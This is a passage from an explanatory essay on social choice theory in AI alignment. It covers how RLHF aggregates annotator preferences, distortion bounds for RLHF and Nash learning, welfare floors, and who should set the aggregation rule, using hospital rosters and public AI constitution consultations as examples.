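The fitted rewards are 0.31 for the balanced response, 0 for the blunt one and −1.24 for the rambling one. They predict the wrong win rate for every pair but the right overall win rate for each response, which is 70 per cent for the balanced one, 60 per cent for the blunt one and 20 per cent for the rambling one. The balanced response comes first, although a majority prefers the blunt one to either alternative. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majority support, and the classic criticism is that it rewards blandness.

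Further training can magnify a small lead in reward. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the starting model's probability of producing each response by e^(k × reward), where k is larger when the developer penalises drift from that model less. At k = 10, a reward gap of 0.31 multiplies the ratio of the balanced response's probability to the blunt one's by more than 20.

### Where the derivation stops applying

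The derivation assumes that the developer knows the annotators' preferences for every pair of responses, that the reward model can give each response any score, and that a finite set of best scores exists. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible pairs, and one neural network scores all responses to all prompts, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others.

With unrestricted scores, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is one way to build a reward model. All comparisons then share one set of weights, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong if few others resemble it. The Borda rule therefore describes the loss function's optimum under unrestricted scores better than it describes any particular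 trained model.

Even in the ideal case, the result depends on which responses the developer compares. If the rambling response were missing, the blunt one would have the higher reward, because 60 per cent prefer it to the balanced one. If a response counts as tied with itself, the balanced response leads only when rambling responses make up more than 20 per cent of the candidates. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so this percentage may depend more on sampling than on anyone's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but a designer who uses it has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

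Some developers also collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. This data-cleaning step changes the aggregation rule. Fitting a reward model to the majority labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The blunt response wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

### How strength of preference disappears

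Suppose people ask a medical question, and the model can give a technical answer or a plain one. Sixty per cent of annotators have some training and find both answers useful. The other 40 per cent cannot follow the technical answer at all.

| Answer | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| technical | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| plain | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

If everyone picks the answer they prefer, the technical one wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so it gets the higher Borda score and reward. It would also win on majority labels. The plain answer has a much higher average utility, but the labels would look the same if the 40 per cent barely minded which answer they got. Recruiting more annotators would only make the estimate of the 60 per cent more precise.

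Asking each annotator for more than one comparison can reveal how preferences differ across a population. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, with one comparison per person, a learner cannot tell a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. An egalitarian developer would want to treat those populations very differently. With two comparisons per person, and some assumptions about the structure of preferences, a learner can work out the mix of preferences in the population and optimise any welfare function. Asking people to pick the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to answer, can also provide information that a single comparison leaves out.

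### Bounds on the loss of average utility

People's inconsistency also helps show how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that someone chooses response y over z with probability σ(β × (u(y) − u(z))), where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 10, the trained annotators in the medical example choose the technical answer only 73 per cent of the time, because they are nearly indifferent. The others almost always choose the plain answer, so it wins 56 per cent of all comparisons. The trained annotators are consistent enough for the technical answer to win only when β exceeds about 16.

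Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion. This is the best average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A policy here is a set of probabilities for producing each response. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 that people might get half of what was possible. They prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

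(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for prompts with many possible responses. This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10.

The proof uses a small minority with an intense preference. Suppose that 2.5 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. At β = 5, the minority almost always chooses the special response, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every response wins half of its comparisons. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, against 0.010 for each of the others, but the comparison data don't reflect this difference, so no rule can use them to identify the best response.

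| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

The entries in the table hold for large β. The upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit is the square of the formula above, which is 1.17 at β = 1 and 25 at β = 10.

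RLHF does worse when developers limit how far the policy can move from the starting model, because the reward model may be accurate mainly on responses that the policy cannot produce. Suppose most users value response C at 1, response A at slightly above 0 and response B at 0, while a tiny minority values only B. Almost every comparison in the data includes C, which usually beats both A and B, but the minority can give B slightly more wins than A and therefore a higher reward. If the starting model almost never produces C and the policy cannot move far enough to learn it, A and B are effectively the only options. RLHF then favors B, even though its average value is far lower than A's.

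This example requires comparison data that differ greatly from the starting model's own output. Developers often generate the responses with the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how far RLHF's distortion can exceed the lower bound of about β in that case. The results in which distortion is unbounded require a developer to choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing each independently. All of these results are worst cases for a single prompt, so they show what losses a method cannot rule out but provide little information about typical losses.

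### Pooled feedback as a randomly drawn annotator

An average can hide who gains and who loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues track how a trained model affects each person, and assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features.

For example, suppose a system faces two queries equally often and chooses between responses A and B for each. In query 1, A has 2 more points of detail than B and 1 fewer point of caution, a difference of (2, −1). In query 2, A has 1 more point of detail and 2 more of caution, a difference of (1, 2). Leila values a point of detail at 3 and a point of caution at 1. Sam values a point of detail at −1 and a point of caution at 1.

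The system's impact vector is

ψ = average over queries of (chance of choosing A − ½) × (features of A − features of B)

If the system always chooses A, it delivers 0.75 more points of detail and 0.25 more points of caution per query than it would by tossing a coin each time, so its impact is (0.75, 0.25). Leila's welfare is 3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 2.5, and Sam's is −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, so Sam would be better off with the coin.

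Welfare is linear in the impact vector because each person's utility is linear in the features, and the vector records how much of each feature the system delivers on average. Two systems with the same impact therefore give everybody the same welfare, even if they handle individual queries differently. Optimising over impacts is easier than optimising over a model's parameters, which affect welfare through a nonlinear function. The set of impacts that some model could achieve is a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the point with the greatest weighted sum of welfare is a standard linear program.

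The training loss leads to a simple description of pooled feedback in these terms. At the best fit,

average over queries of (model's chance of choosing A − share of labels for A) × (features of A − features of B) = 0

The model therefore has the same average impact as a system that answers each query by drawing an annotator at random and copying that person's choice. This requires the linear utilities and training queries distributed like those the model will face in use. On any particular query, the model may still choose A more or less often than the annotators did.

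The equivalence also assumes that the system chooses between two responses with the probabilities it has learned. If a developer instead trains a language model for high reward with only a weak penalty for drift, the model moves towards the response with the highest Borda score. In the medical example with decisive annotators, copying a random person gives the technical answer 60 per cent of the time and an average utility of 0.74. Always giving the answer with the higher reward gives an average utility of 0.60. Both methods do worse here than ignoring the feedback and tossing a coin between the two answers, which would give 0.77.

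If annotators always choose what they prefer, and each annotator's chance of labelling a query is the same for every query, pooling their feedback has the same effect as a random dictatorship. This rule picks one person by lottery and does what that person prefers. Each person's odds depend on who is in the annotator pool and how many labels each person provides. If some people label only certain topics, the odds vary by query, and the result is a weighted vote on each query.

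Both versions are strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A person can change only which response they pick, and picking the one they like less can only hurt them. This no longer holds when people answer with some randomness. Someone who mildly prefers A and would choose it 73 per cent of the time gains influence by choosing it every time, and the developer can't tell this exaggeration from a strong preference.

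The welfare loss under a random dictatorship also has no upper limit. The loss is greatest when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way, because the lottery usually picks someone with the weak preference.

### Welfare floors and what they cost

A developer who works with impact vectors can add a welfare floor, which is a minimum level of welfare for each person. Each floor is a linear condition, so the problem stays easy to solve. In the example, every rule below chooses A in query 2 because both people prefer it, and the rules differ only on query 1.

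| Rule | Chance of A in query 1 | Leila | Sam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utilitarian | 100% | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| utilitarian with a floor of 0 | 67% | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| copying a random, decisive annotator | 50% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| egalitarian | 25% | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

With the floor, Leila loses 0.83 points and Sam gains 0.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that adding a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here the system acts as though Sam's welfare counted 5/3 times as much as Leila's. The result is still a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi's theorem requires, but the floor determines the weights, which would change if the queries or the people changed.

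A developer must also choose how high to set the floor. A floor of zero ensures that nobody does worse than under coin tosses. The developer could instead guarantee everyone what the random dictatorship would give them, or ensure that nobody loses more than a small fraction of their best possible result. The highest floor that everyone can reach at once gives the egalitarian outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a condition they call public spirit, under which a person may lose something if the group gains enough.

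They calculated the effects of these rules from four collections of human choices: kidney allocation, the Pittsburgh food charity, the Moral Machine survey, and Community Alignment, which contains more than 200,000 comparisons of language-model responses by over 3,000 people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators with at least 20 answers and reduced each response to 15 features. They then fitted a set of preferences to each person and computed how well that person would do under each rule. They did not train a language model on the results.

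Some of the 2,387 annotators did worse than they would have under coin tosses, whether the system followed the utilitarian rule, pooled feedback or the random dictatorship. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. The loss was due to a small number of people whose welfare would otherwise have been below the floor. Removing any of them from the calculation let the system move back towards the utilitarian choice and made everyone else better off.

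The next table shows how much of the best possible total the random dictatorship lost when everyone had an equal chance of being drawn. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they split evenly.

| Data | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 |
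| food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss from the lottery was larger where people were more evenly divided. None of the datasets contained the extreme pattern that makes the loss unlimited. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed over how much each one mattered.

These figures depend on how well the fitted preferences describe people. On choices left out of the fitting, the linear model predicted 88 per cent correctly for kidneys and 75 per cent for Community Alignment, but only 60 per cent for the Moral Machine, where random guessing would get 50. Some annotators who seem to be harmed may therefore be people whose preferences the model got wrong. When Wojtowicz and colleagues allowed utilities to curve, the welfare estimates for individuals in Community Alignment correlated at 0.79 with the original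 ones, so the broad pattern held up better than the result for any one person.

Comparing these estimates between people is harder to defend because, like the kidney scores, they treat consistent choices as strong preferences. A utilitarian sum of them therefore gives careful annotators more weight, and the "best possible total" in the table includes that weighting.

### Protecting the worst-off group

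Several training methods replace the pooled reward with a rule that the developer states openly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the egalitarian rule to groups of annotators. They prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences, and that the minimum error grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. In their film-review example, the majority cares only that reviews are positive, and the minority cares only that they are short. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

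Their method requires no prior information about who belongs to which group. It alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each reward model to its assigned annotators. It then trains the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward of any group, with the usual penalty for drift. *MPO* (2025) points out that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards under the least favourable weights.

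Pairwise choices cannot supply the comparable utility levels that the egalitarian rule needs, because each group's zero is arbitrary in a Bradley-Terry fit. In the medical example, using the stated utilities, the egalitarian system gives the plain answer 91 per cent of the time and the technical one 9 per cent. If the developer sets each group's worst answer to zero, the trained group's utilities become 0.1 for the technical answer and 0 for the plain one, while the other group's stay at 0 and 1. The system then gives the technical answer 91 per cent of the time, although both versions fit the comparisons equally well. A developer who uses this method therefore chooses a zero point for each group, and should be able to justify the choice.

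Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two language models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2-7B, and report that it outperformed existing methods. Both models are small and old by the standards of current commercial systems.

### Winning comparisons without a reward

In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, without assigning rewards to responses. Two policies then play a game in which each produces a response and the preferred response wins. The developer seeks a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. The method's name refers to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, not to the Nash rule.

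For a single prompt, this matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the poem example, the policy always gives blunt feedback, because a majority prefers it to both alternatives. If majorities form a cycle, as the nurses' did over rosters X, Y and Z, the policy divides its probability among the responses in the cycle. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the overall chance of giving that answer, but adding a near-copy can.

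Nash learning has low distortion because its policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a policy with a much lower average utility could not win that often. This proof holds for any drift limit and any way of choosing the pairs, and its upper bound on distortion exactly matches the lower bound for every method that uses one comparison per user.

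The guarantee cannot make up for information that people never gave. If the annotators in the medical example are fully decisive, Nash learning gives the technical answer every time, for an average of 0.60. The guarantee also doesn't protect minorities as such, because it depends on how many people prefer a response, regardless of how badly the others fare.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports experiments on summarising text, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a more stable version of the training procedure to large language models. These experiments show that developers can run the method at scale. The distortion bounds are theorems about ideal data. To learn whether the method makes real users better off, researchers would have to measure those users' utilities separately.

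### Comparing policies without a common scale

*Policy Aggregation* (2024), by Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia, starts with a separate utility function for each person and replaces each policy's utility with the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. A score of 0.8 means the person prefers that policy to 80 per cent of the possible policies. Doubling someone's utilities or adding a constant to all of them leaves these shares unchanged, so a developer can apply voting rules to the shares without deciding how to compare one person's utilities with another's.

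In the medical example, a policy is the probability q of giving the technical answer. The trained group prefers higher values of q, so a policy's share is q for them and 1 − q for the other group. Averaging the shares over the population, as a version of the Borda rule would, gives 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The system therefore always gives the technical answer, and the strength of the minority's preference again has no effect. Maximising the lower of the two shares gives q = ½. Each group then gets a policy it prefers to half of the alternatives, and the average utility is 0.77.

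Avoiding a common scale makes the result depend on how designers describe the possible policies. Suppose the system has two wordings of the plain answer, which everyone considers equally good. Most ways of dividing probability among the three answers give the technical one less than half, so a policy with q = ½ is now better than 75 per cent of policies for the trained group but only 25 per cent for the other group. Maximising the lower of these two shares reduces q to 0.29. Support for policy aggregation so far comes from theory and simulated decision problems. Computing such shares for a language model would be much harder, because its set of possible policies is vast.

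### Giving different users different answers

Some of these conflicts exist only because every user receives the same policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to systems that know something about each user, such as their settings or stored preferences. The developer specifies the groups of users in advance, and one person may belong to several. The trained policy meets the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, even though each user supplies only one comparison. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Training therefore needs about ten times as many comparisons in total if the smallest group contains 1 per cent of users than if it contains 10 per cent.

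If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the drift limit allows the system to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the medical example, a system that identified which users had medical training could give each group its favourite answer and reach an average utility of 1.0, more than any single policy can achieve.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and checked the results against other people's ratings. With their method, the distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. A second test used ratings that a language model had generated for six answers to one question. Neither test involved training a language model.

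Tailoring answers this way works for coffee and for explaining a medical question, where one person's answer leaves no one else worse off. It doesn't help the hospital choose a roster, because Maria, Tom and Yusuf all have to work the same one.

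## Whose rule to follow when stakeholders disagree about it

The three nurses share one roster, so the hospital needs one rule for choosing it. Several parties could claim the right to set that rule. The ward manager runs the system, the nurses work the shifts, and the public uses and pays for the hospital. Experts know what night work does to people, and the company that built the system sets its defaults.

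### The operator

Many definitions of alignment refer to what "we" want without saying who "we" are. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two goals that writers on alignment often conflate. A system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, and socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

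The case for following the operator is that people delegate tasks to get what they asked for. An operator usually understands the task and can correct mistakes, and following one person's goals avoids the aggregation problem. Open societies also value people's freedom to make their own choices, such as how to design a product. A system that consulted everyone affected before each action would remove much of that freedom.

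The main objection concerns externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated for them. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. The system does what he wants, and a directly aligned scheduling system would likewise give every good shift to the manager's friends if the manager wanted that. Korinek and Balwit do not want to eliminate all externalities, since a system that creates a great deal of value may be worth running even if it displaces some jobs. But an operator who receives most of the value is poorly placed to judge whether the harm to others is acceptable.

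Korinek and Balwit point out that even a perfectly altruistic operator, whose goals would match society's, becomes a dictator if she misjudges what other people want or if they change their minds. The ward manager Priya cares about the worst-off nurse, but the nurses might reject her exponent of −0.5, and without some democratic process they would have no way to correct her.

### The people affected

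Many people believe that individuals should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum calls this the procedural justification for basing an AI system's ethics on society's views, and compares it to the American slogan "no taxation without representation". The people affected also know things that others don't, such as which shifts are hardest to combine with childcare.

However, they would be judging their own case. If the choice is between (9, 4, 1) and (4, 4, 4), Maria gains from a high exponent p and Yusuf from a low one, so each may vote for the p that gives them the better roster. In the tree-harvesting experiments, people who knew their own position were less willing to help the disadvantaged. The hospital could weaken this motive by asking nurses to choose a rule for several years at once, before anyone knows who will benefit.

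It is also hard to say who is affected. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Leaving children out could change the result, because young people differ from their elders on some moral questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and a system that gives standing only to the living might let them use up resources that later people will need. A designer might want to exclude people with cruel aims, but would then have to define who they are, and such definitions can change dramatically, as those of madness have. Accepting whoever chooses to take part is no safer. Twitter users who chose to talk to Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly taught it to be obscene.

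When a developer cannot ask everyone, Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Stakeholders could also elect representatives, or delegate their say to someone they trust, who could delegate it again. These methods make it practical to consult a large population, but each requires a list of people entitled to take part.

### The wider public

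A public process can include affected people whom nobody thought to list, and most members of the public have no personal stake in one ward's roster. Public decisions can also have a legitimacy that private ones lack, because people who lose a fair vote have some reason to accept the result. This legitimacy matters more when a system makes decisions for a whole country. Conitzer and colleagues add that diverse input makes a developer less likely to miss something important.

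Baum sees a tension between the procedural argument and the argument that crowds reach better decisions. The latter depends on a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. Someone who has such a standard could build it into the system directly, which the procedural argument was meant to prevent.

A majority with little at stake can outvote the few people a decision would harm. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so a large society would rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. They call this a partial ordering, and count a system as socially aligned if its choices never contradict that ordering. Human rights similarly protect certain freedoms and entitlements while leaving most other choices open.

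A partial ordering can still settle many decisions. Suppose the hospital has a committee of three people who work no night shifts: Grace, Daniel and Ruth. All three weigh the nurses equally and use a power mean, with p = 1 for Grace, 0.2 for Daniel and −5 for Ruth. They score the roster (6, 4, 3) at 4.33, 4.19 and 3.56. All three therefore prefer this roster to an even one worth 3.5 to each nurse, and prefer an even one worth 4.5 to this roster. They disagree only if the even roster is worth between 3.56 and 4.33. The system could act on its own outside that range and refer decisions within it to the committee.

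### Experts and officials

Experts know facts that most stakeholders do not, and elected officials are accountable to voters. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a developer need not weight everyone's feedback equally, as a democratic election would, and might give experienced evaluators more weight.

But knowing what a policy will do doesn't tell you which trade-offs are fair. A sleep researcher can estimate how much another night shift would harm Yusuf, but has no special authority to say how large a gain for Maria would justify it. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, gives an example from climate economics, where models use a discount rate to set how much future costs and benefits count. In 2007 Nicholas Stern used a relatively low rate and recommended rapid, aggressive cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a relatively high one and recommended slow, moderate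 cuts. The rate partly expresses a view about fairness between generations, yet modellers choose it without asking the public. Manski also warns that economists sometimes pick a welfare function because it supports a policy they already favour.

One solution is for experts to estimate the utilities and other people to choose the rule. This division is useful but incomplete, because the recovered exponent depends on the scale the experts use to measure welfare. The hospital would therefore need to explain the scale to the committee before asking it to choose a rule.

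### The developer

One argument for following the developer's rule is that a developer has to make some decisions before a system can learn from anyone. A developer can also refuse to serve operators who would harm others, which individual nurses cannot do. Baum cites an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Developers also have customers to please, and the field draws heavily on men from certain backgrounds.

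Baum argues that developers cannot avoid ethical decisions by telling an AI system to follow society, because they must first decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them (aggregation).

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) treats the same problem as a security risk. Designers can bias the result by giving standing only to their allies, asking loaded questions, or grouping people the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. Outsiders can instead change the population. In an extreme example, someone kills everyone who holds a rival ethical view, and a system designed to follow the values of the living then adopts the killer's. Designers need a separate standard to rule this out, because a standard drawn from the survivors' values would already reflect the killing. The standard also has to distinguish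 bad influence from good, since teaching ethics changes people's values too.

Baum shows that somebody must make the first decision, but it need not be permanent. Once American women had the vote, they could help make later decisions. A developer could similarly commit to letting a wider group revise who has standing. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people decide democratically how much weight each stakeholder group receives at each stage of development, for example through a deliberative council advised by experts. The first stage is deciding whether to build the system at all, and later stages include choosing data, labels and training objectives. Somebody would still have to appoint the first council, but its members could publish their reasons and change the arrangements later.

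### Averaging the exponents

Suppose the hospital accepts the committee's authority, and Grace, Daniel and Ruth must choose between (6, 4, 3) and (4, 4, 4). The two rosters tie at p = −1, so anyone with a higher exponent prefers the uneven one. Grace and Daniel choose (6, 4, 3), and Ruth chooses (4, 4, 4).

Averaging their exponents looks like a fair compromise, but the average is

(1 + 0.2 − 5) / 3 = −1.27

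which is below −1. A system using the average would choose (4, 4, 4), although two of the three members prefer the other roster.

Ruth has so much influence because her exponent is far from the others. If she were a strict egalitarian, with an exponent of minus infinity, the average exponent would be minus infinity however many utilitarians joined the committee. But distances between exponents have no fixed meaning, so the hospital could instead record each person's view as 1/(2 − p), which runs from 1 for a utilitarian to 0 for a strict egalitarian. The three views become 1, 0.56 and 0.14. Their average is 0.57, which corresponds to p = 0.23, and the system chooses (6, 4, 3) even though nobody has changed their mind.

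### When the median agrees with the majority

The median exponent, 0.2, selects (6, 4, 3), which is also the majority's choice. The two agree whenever the preferred roster changes at most once as p rises, the committee has an odd number of members, and nobody's exponent is exactly at the threshold where the preference changes. Everyone above the threshold then prefers one roster and everyone below it prefers the other, so the member with the median exponent must be in the larger group.

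If every pair of rosters has at most one threshold, the median member's ranking of the whole list is also the majority's. Majority voting then cannot produce a cycle, because a ranking by one person's power mean never contains one. A pair always has at most one threshold when one of its rosters gives everyone equal welfare. The same is true when the system affects only two people and they count equally, because either one roster is at least as good for both, or one is more unequal and becomes preferable only once p is high enough.

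With three or more people affected, the preferred roster can change more than once. Suppose another committee has one utilitarian, one supporter of the Nash rule and one egalitarian, and must choose among these rosters:

| Roster | Sum | Product | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 2, 2) | 19 | 60 | 2 |
| (9, 8, 1) | 18 | 72 | 1 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 64 | 4 |

The median exponent is 0, which corresponds to the Nash rule, and this rule selects the roster (9, 8, 1). But the utilitarian and the egalitarian both prefer (15, 2, 2), the utilitarian because its sum is higher and the egalitarian because its lowest utility is higher. The median rule therefore picks a roster that loses a majority vote to (15, 2, 2).

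Majority voting does no better here. Two of the three members prefer (15, 2, 2) to (9, 8, 1), two prefer (9, 8, 1) to (4, 4, 4), and two prefer (4, 4, 4) to (15, 2, 2). This is Condorcet's cycle again, even though the members are all impartial, agree on every utility, and disagree only about fairness.

A hospital can check in advance whether the median exponent is a safe summary of its committee's majority view. For each pair of rosters it is considering, it can calculate which one wins at each exponent between the members' lowest and highest. If the winner changes no more than once for every pair, the median is safe to use.

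### Incentives to exaggerate

Averaging also rewards people for overstating their views. If Grace claims an exponent of 2 instead of 1, the average rises to −0.93 and the system chooses the roster she wants. Ruth can respond by claiming −10, which lowers the average to −2.6. If the hospital rejects exponents above 1 because they reward inequality, Grace can no longer exaggerate, but Ruth still can.

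Conitzer and colleagues describe the same problem with ratings of AI responses. Suppose one evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, and two others give it 6. If the first evaluator rates honestly, the average is 5. A rating of 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to what the evaluator wants. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't help. More generally, misreporting under the median never helps someone who only wants the result to be closer to their honest rating.

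The same protection applies to exponents when the committee compares two rosters with one threshold. Grace is already above the median, so claiming an even higher exponent has no effect, and claiming one below 0.2 could only move the median away from her.

The median can reward lying when preferences switch more than once. On the second committee, the median of honest reports selects (9, 8, 1), the egalitarian's least favourite roster. If the egalitarian pretends to be a utilitarian, the exponents become 1, 0 and 1, so the median becomes 1 and the system selects (15, 2, 2), which raises the lowest utility from 1 to 2. Drawing one member by lottery and following that person's rule would remove the incentive to lie, but would leave the choice to chance.

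### A rule for choosing rules

Grace, Daniel and Ruth could also compare the scores their welfare functions give each roster. These scores are all on the scale of the nurses' utilities, which opens up more ways to combine the members' views:

| How the committee combines its views | (6, 4, 3) | (4, 4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | (6, 4, 3) |
| average score | 4.03 | 4 | (6, 4, 3) |
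| lowest score | 3.56 | 4 | (4, 4, 4) |
| largest regret | 0.44 | 0.33 | (4, 4, 4) |

The last row uses minimax regret, a rule from decision theory that Manski considers as a way to combine people's preferences. A member's regret is how far the chosen roster scores below that member's favourite. Ruth's regret for (6, 4, 3) would be 0.44 and Grace's for (4, 4, 4) would be 0.33, so (4, 4, 4) has the smaller maximum regret.

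The committee's disagreement about fairness between nurses has led to a disagreement about how to weigh its own members' views fairly. Manski describes this as a general problem for welfare economics. Economists usually choose the aggregation rule themselves, even when they claim to base welfare on people's own preferences. He suggests they could ask people which rule they prefer, but the answers will differ, and a planner would then need a second-order welfare function to combine them. The planner must therefore base some part of the procedure on something other than the preferences it combines.

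One possible test is whether a group using a procedure to choose among procedures would keep it. If the committee voted between majority voting and averaging exponents, Grace and Daniel would presumably pick majority voting, because it gives them the roster they want. A procedure is hard to defend if its own users would vote to replace it. But passing the test doesn't show that a procedure is fair, since a dictator would also choose dictatorship.

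People often accept a procedure without agreeing on a theory of fairness. They can ask whether it gives anyone an arbitrary advantage, whether it produces clear decisions, and whether they can change it later. They can also try to choose it before they know which side they will be on or, as contractualists propose, look for terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Being able to change the procedure is especially important because societies have often approved of practices that later generations recognised as unjust.

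The hospital should also find out whether the disagreement is really about p. Manski points out that different kinds of equity can be incompatible. If two groups of patients respond differently to a treatment, treating both at the same rate will leave their health unequal, and making their health equal will require different treatment rates. Two committee members who both ask for "equity" may therefore want opposite policies, so it is better to show them specific cases than to ask whether they support a principle.

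### What developers have asked the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles that a language model uses to criticise and compare responses. Conitzer and colleagues quote the researchers who introduced the method as saying they chose the original principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write an alternative constitution for an AI system. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. Polis groups participants with similar voting patterns, then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, which amounts to applying the Nash rule to groups.

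The choice of formula can change which statements succeed. Suppose one group has 700 members and another has 300. A statement supported by 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one has 78.5 per cent support overall, but it scores 0.38 when the two groups' support rates are multiplied. A statement with 75 per cent support in both groups scores 0.56 and ranks higher. Multiplying the rates protects the smaller group from being outvoted, which is a substantive view about fairness that participants did not choose.

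Anthropic's researchers removed some statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the results as principles. They trained an experimental model on this public constitution and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The company later added a principle about disability rights from the project to Claude 3's constitution. The public therefore supplied and ranked ideas, while Anthropic decided who took part, how to combine their votes and what to adopt.

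OpenAI kept a similar division of authority in a project it published in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge responses to contested prompts, and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI then turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, adopting some and declining others. Anthropic's staff wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, and sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

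All of these processes are consultations, in which participants can raise objections that a company's staff missed but cannot overrule the company. Most people affected by the models had no chance to take part, and a sample of American adults cannot represent users elsewhere. A developer could give participants more authority by publishing the aggregation rule in advance and committing to adopt any change that passes a stated threshold, apart from published exceptions.

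### Separate rules for separate groups

Stakeholders who disagree do not always need a shared rule, because different communities could build separate AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split into two groups. The communities could be existing ones, such as countries, or they could be formed by collecting feedback and then grouping people with similar views.

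*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for forming such groups. Each person starts with weights on a set of values, a judgment of how well each option serves each value, and a tolerance that limits how far their views can be from those of anyone they are linked to. An algorithm links people whose views are close enough. At each step, it moves each person's views towards those of the people they are linked to, while pulling them back towards their original views. Links form and break as these distances change, until each connected group settles on one shared set of values.

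They tested the method on data from 876 participants in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Earlier researchers had estimated how much each participant cared about five values, such as cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination, and which values each considered relevant to six policies.

| Tolerance, relative to the distances between pairs of participants | Number of groups |
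|---|---|
| first quartile | 45 |
| median | 8 |
| third quartile | 3 |
| maximum | 1 |

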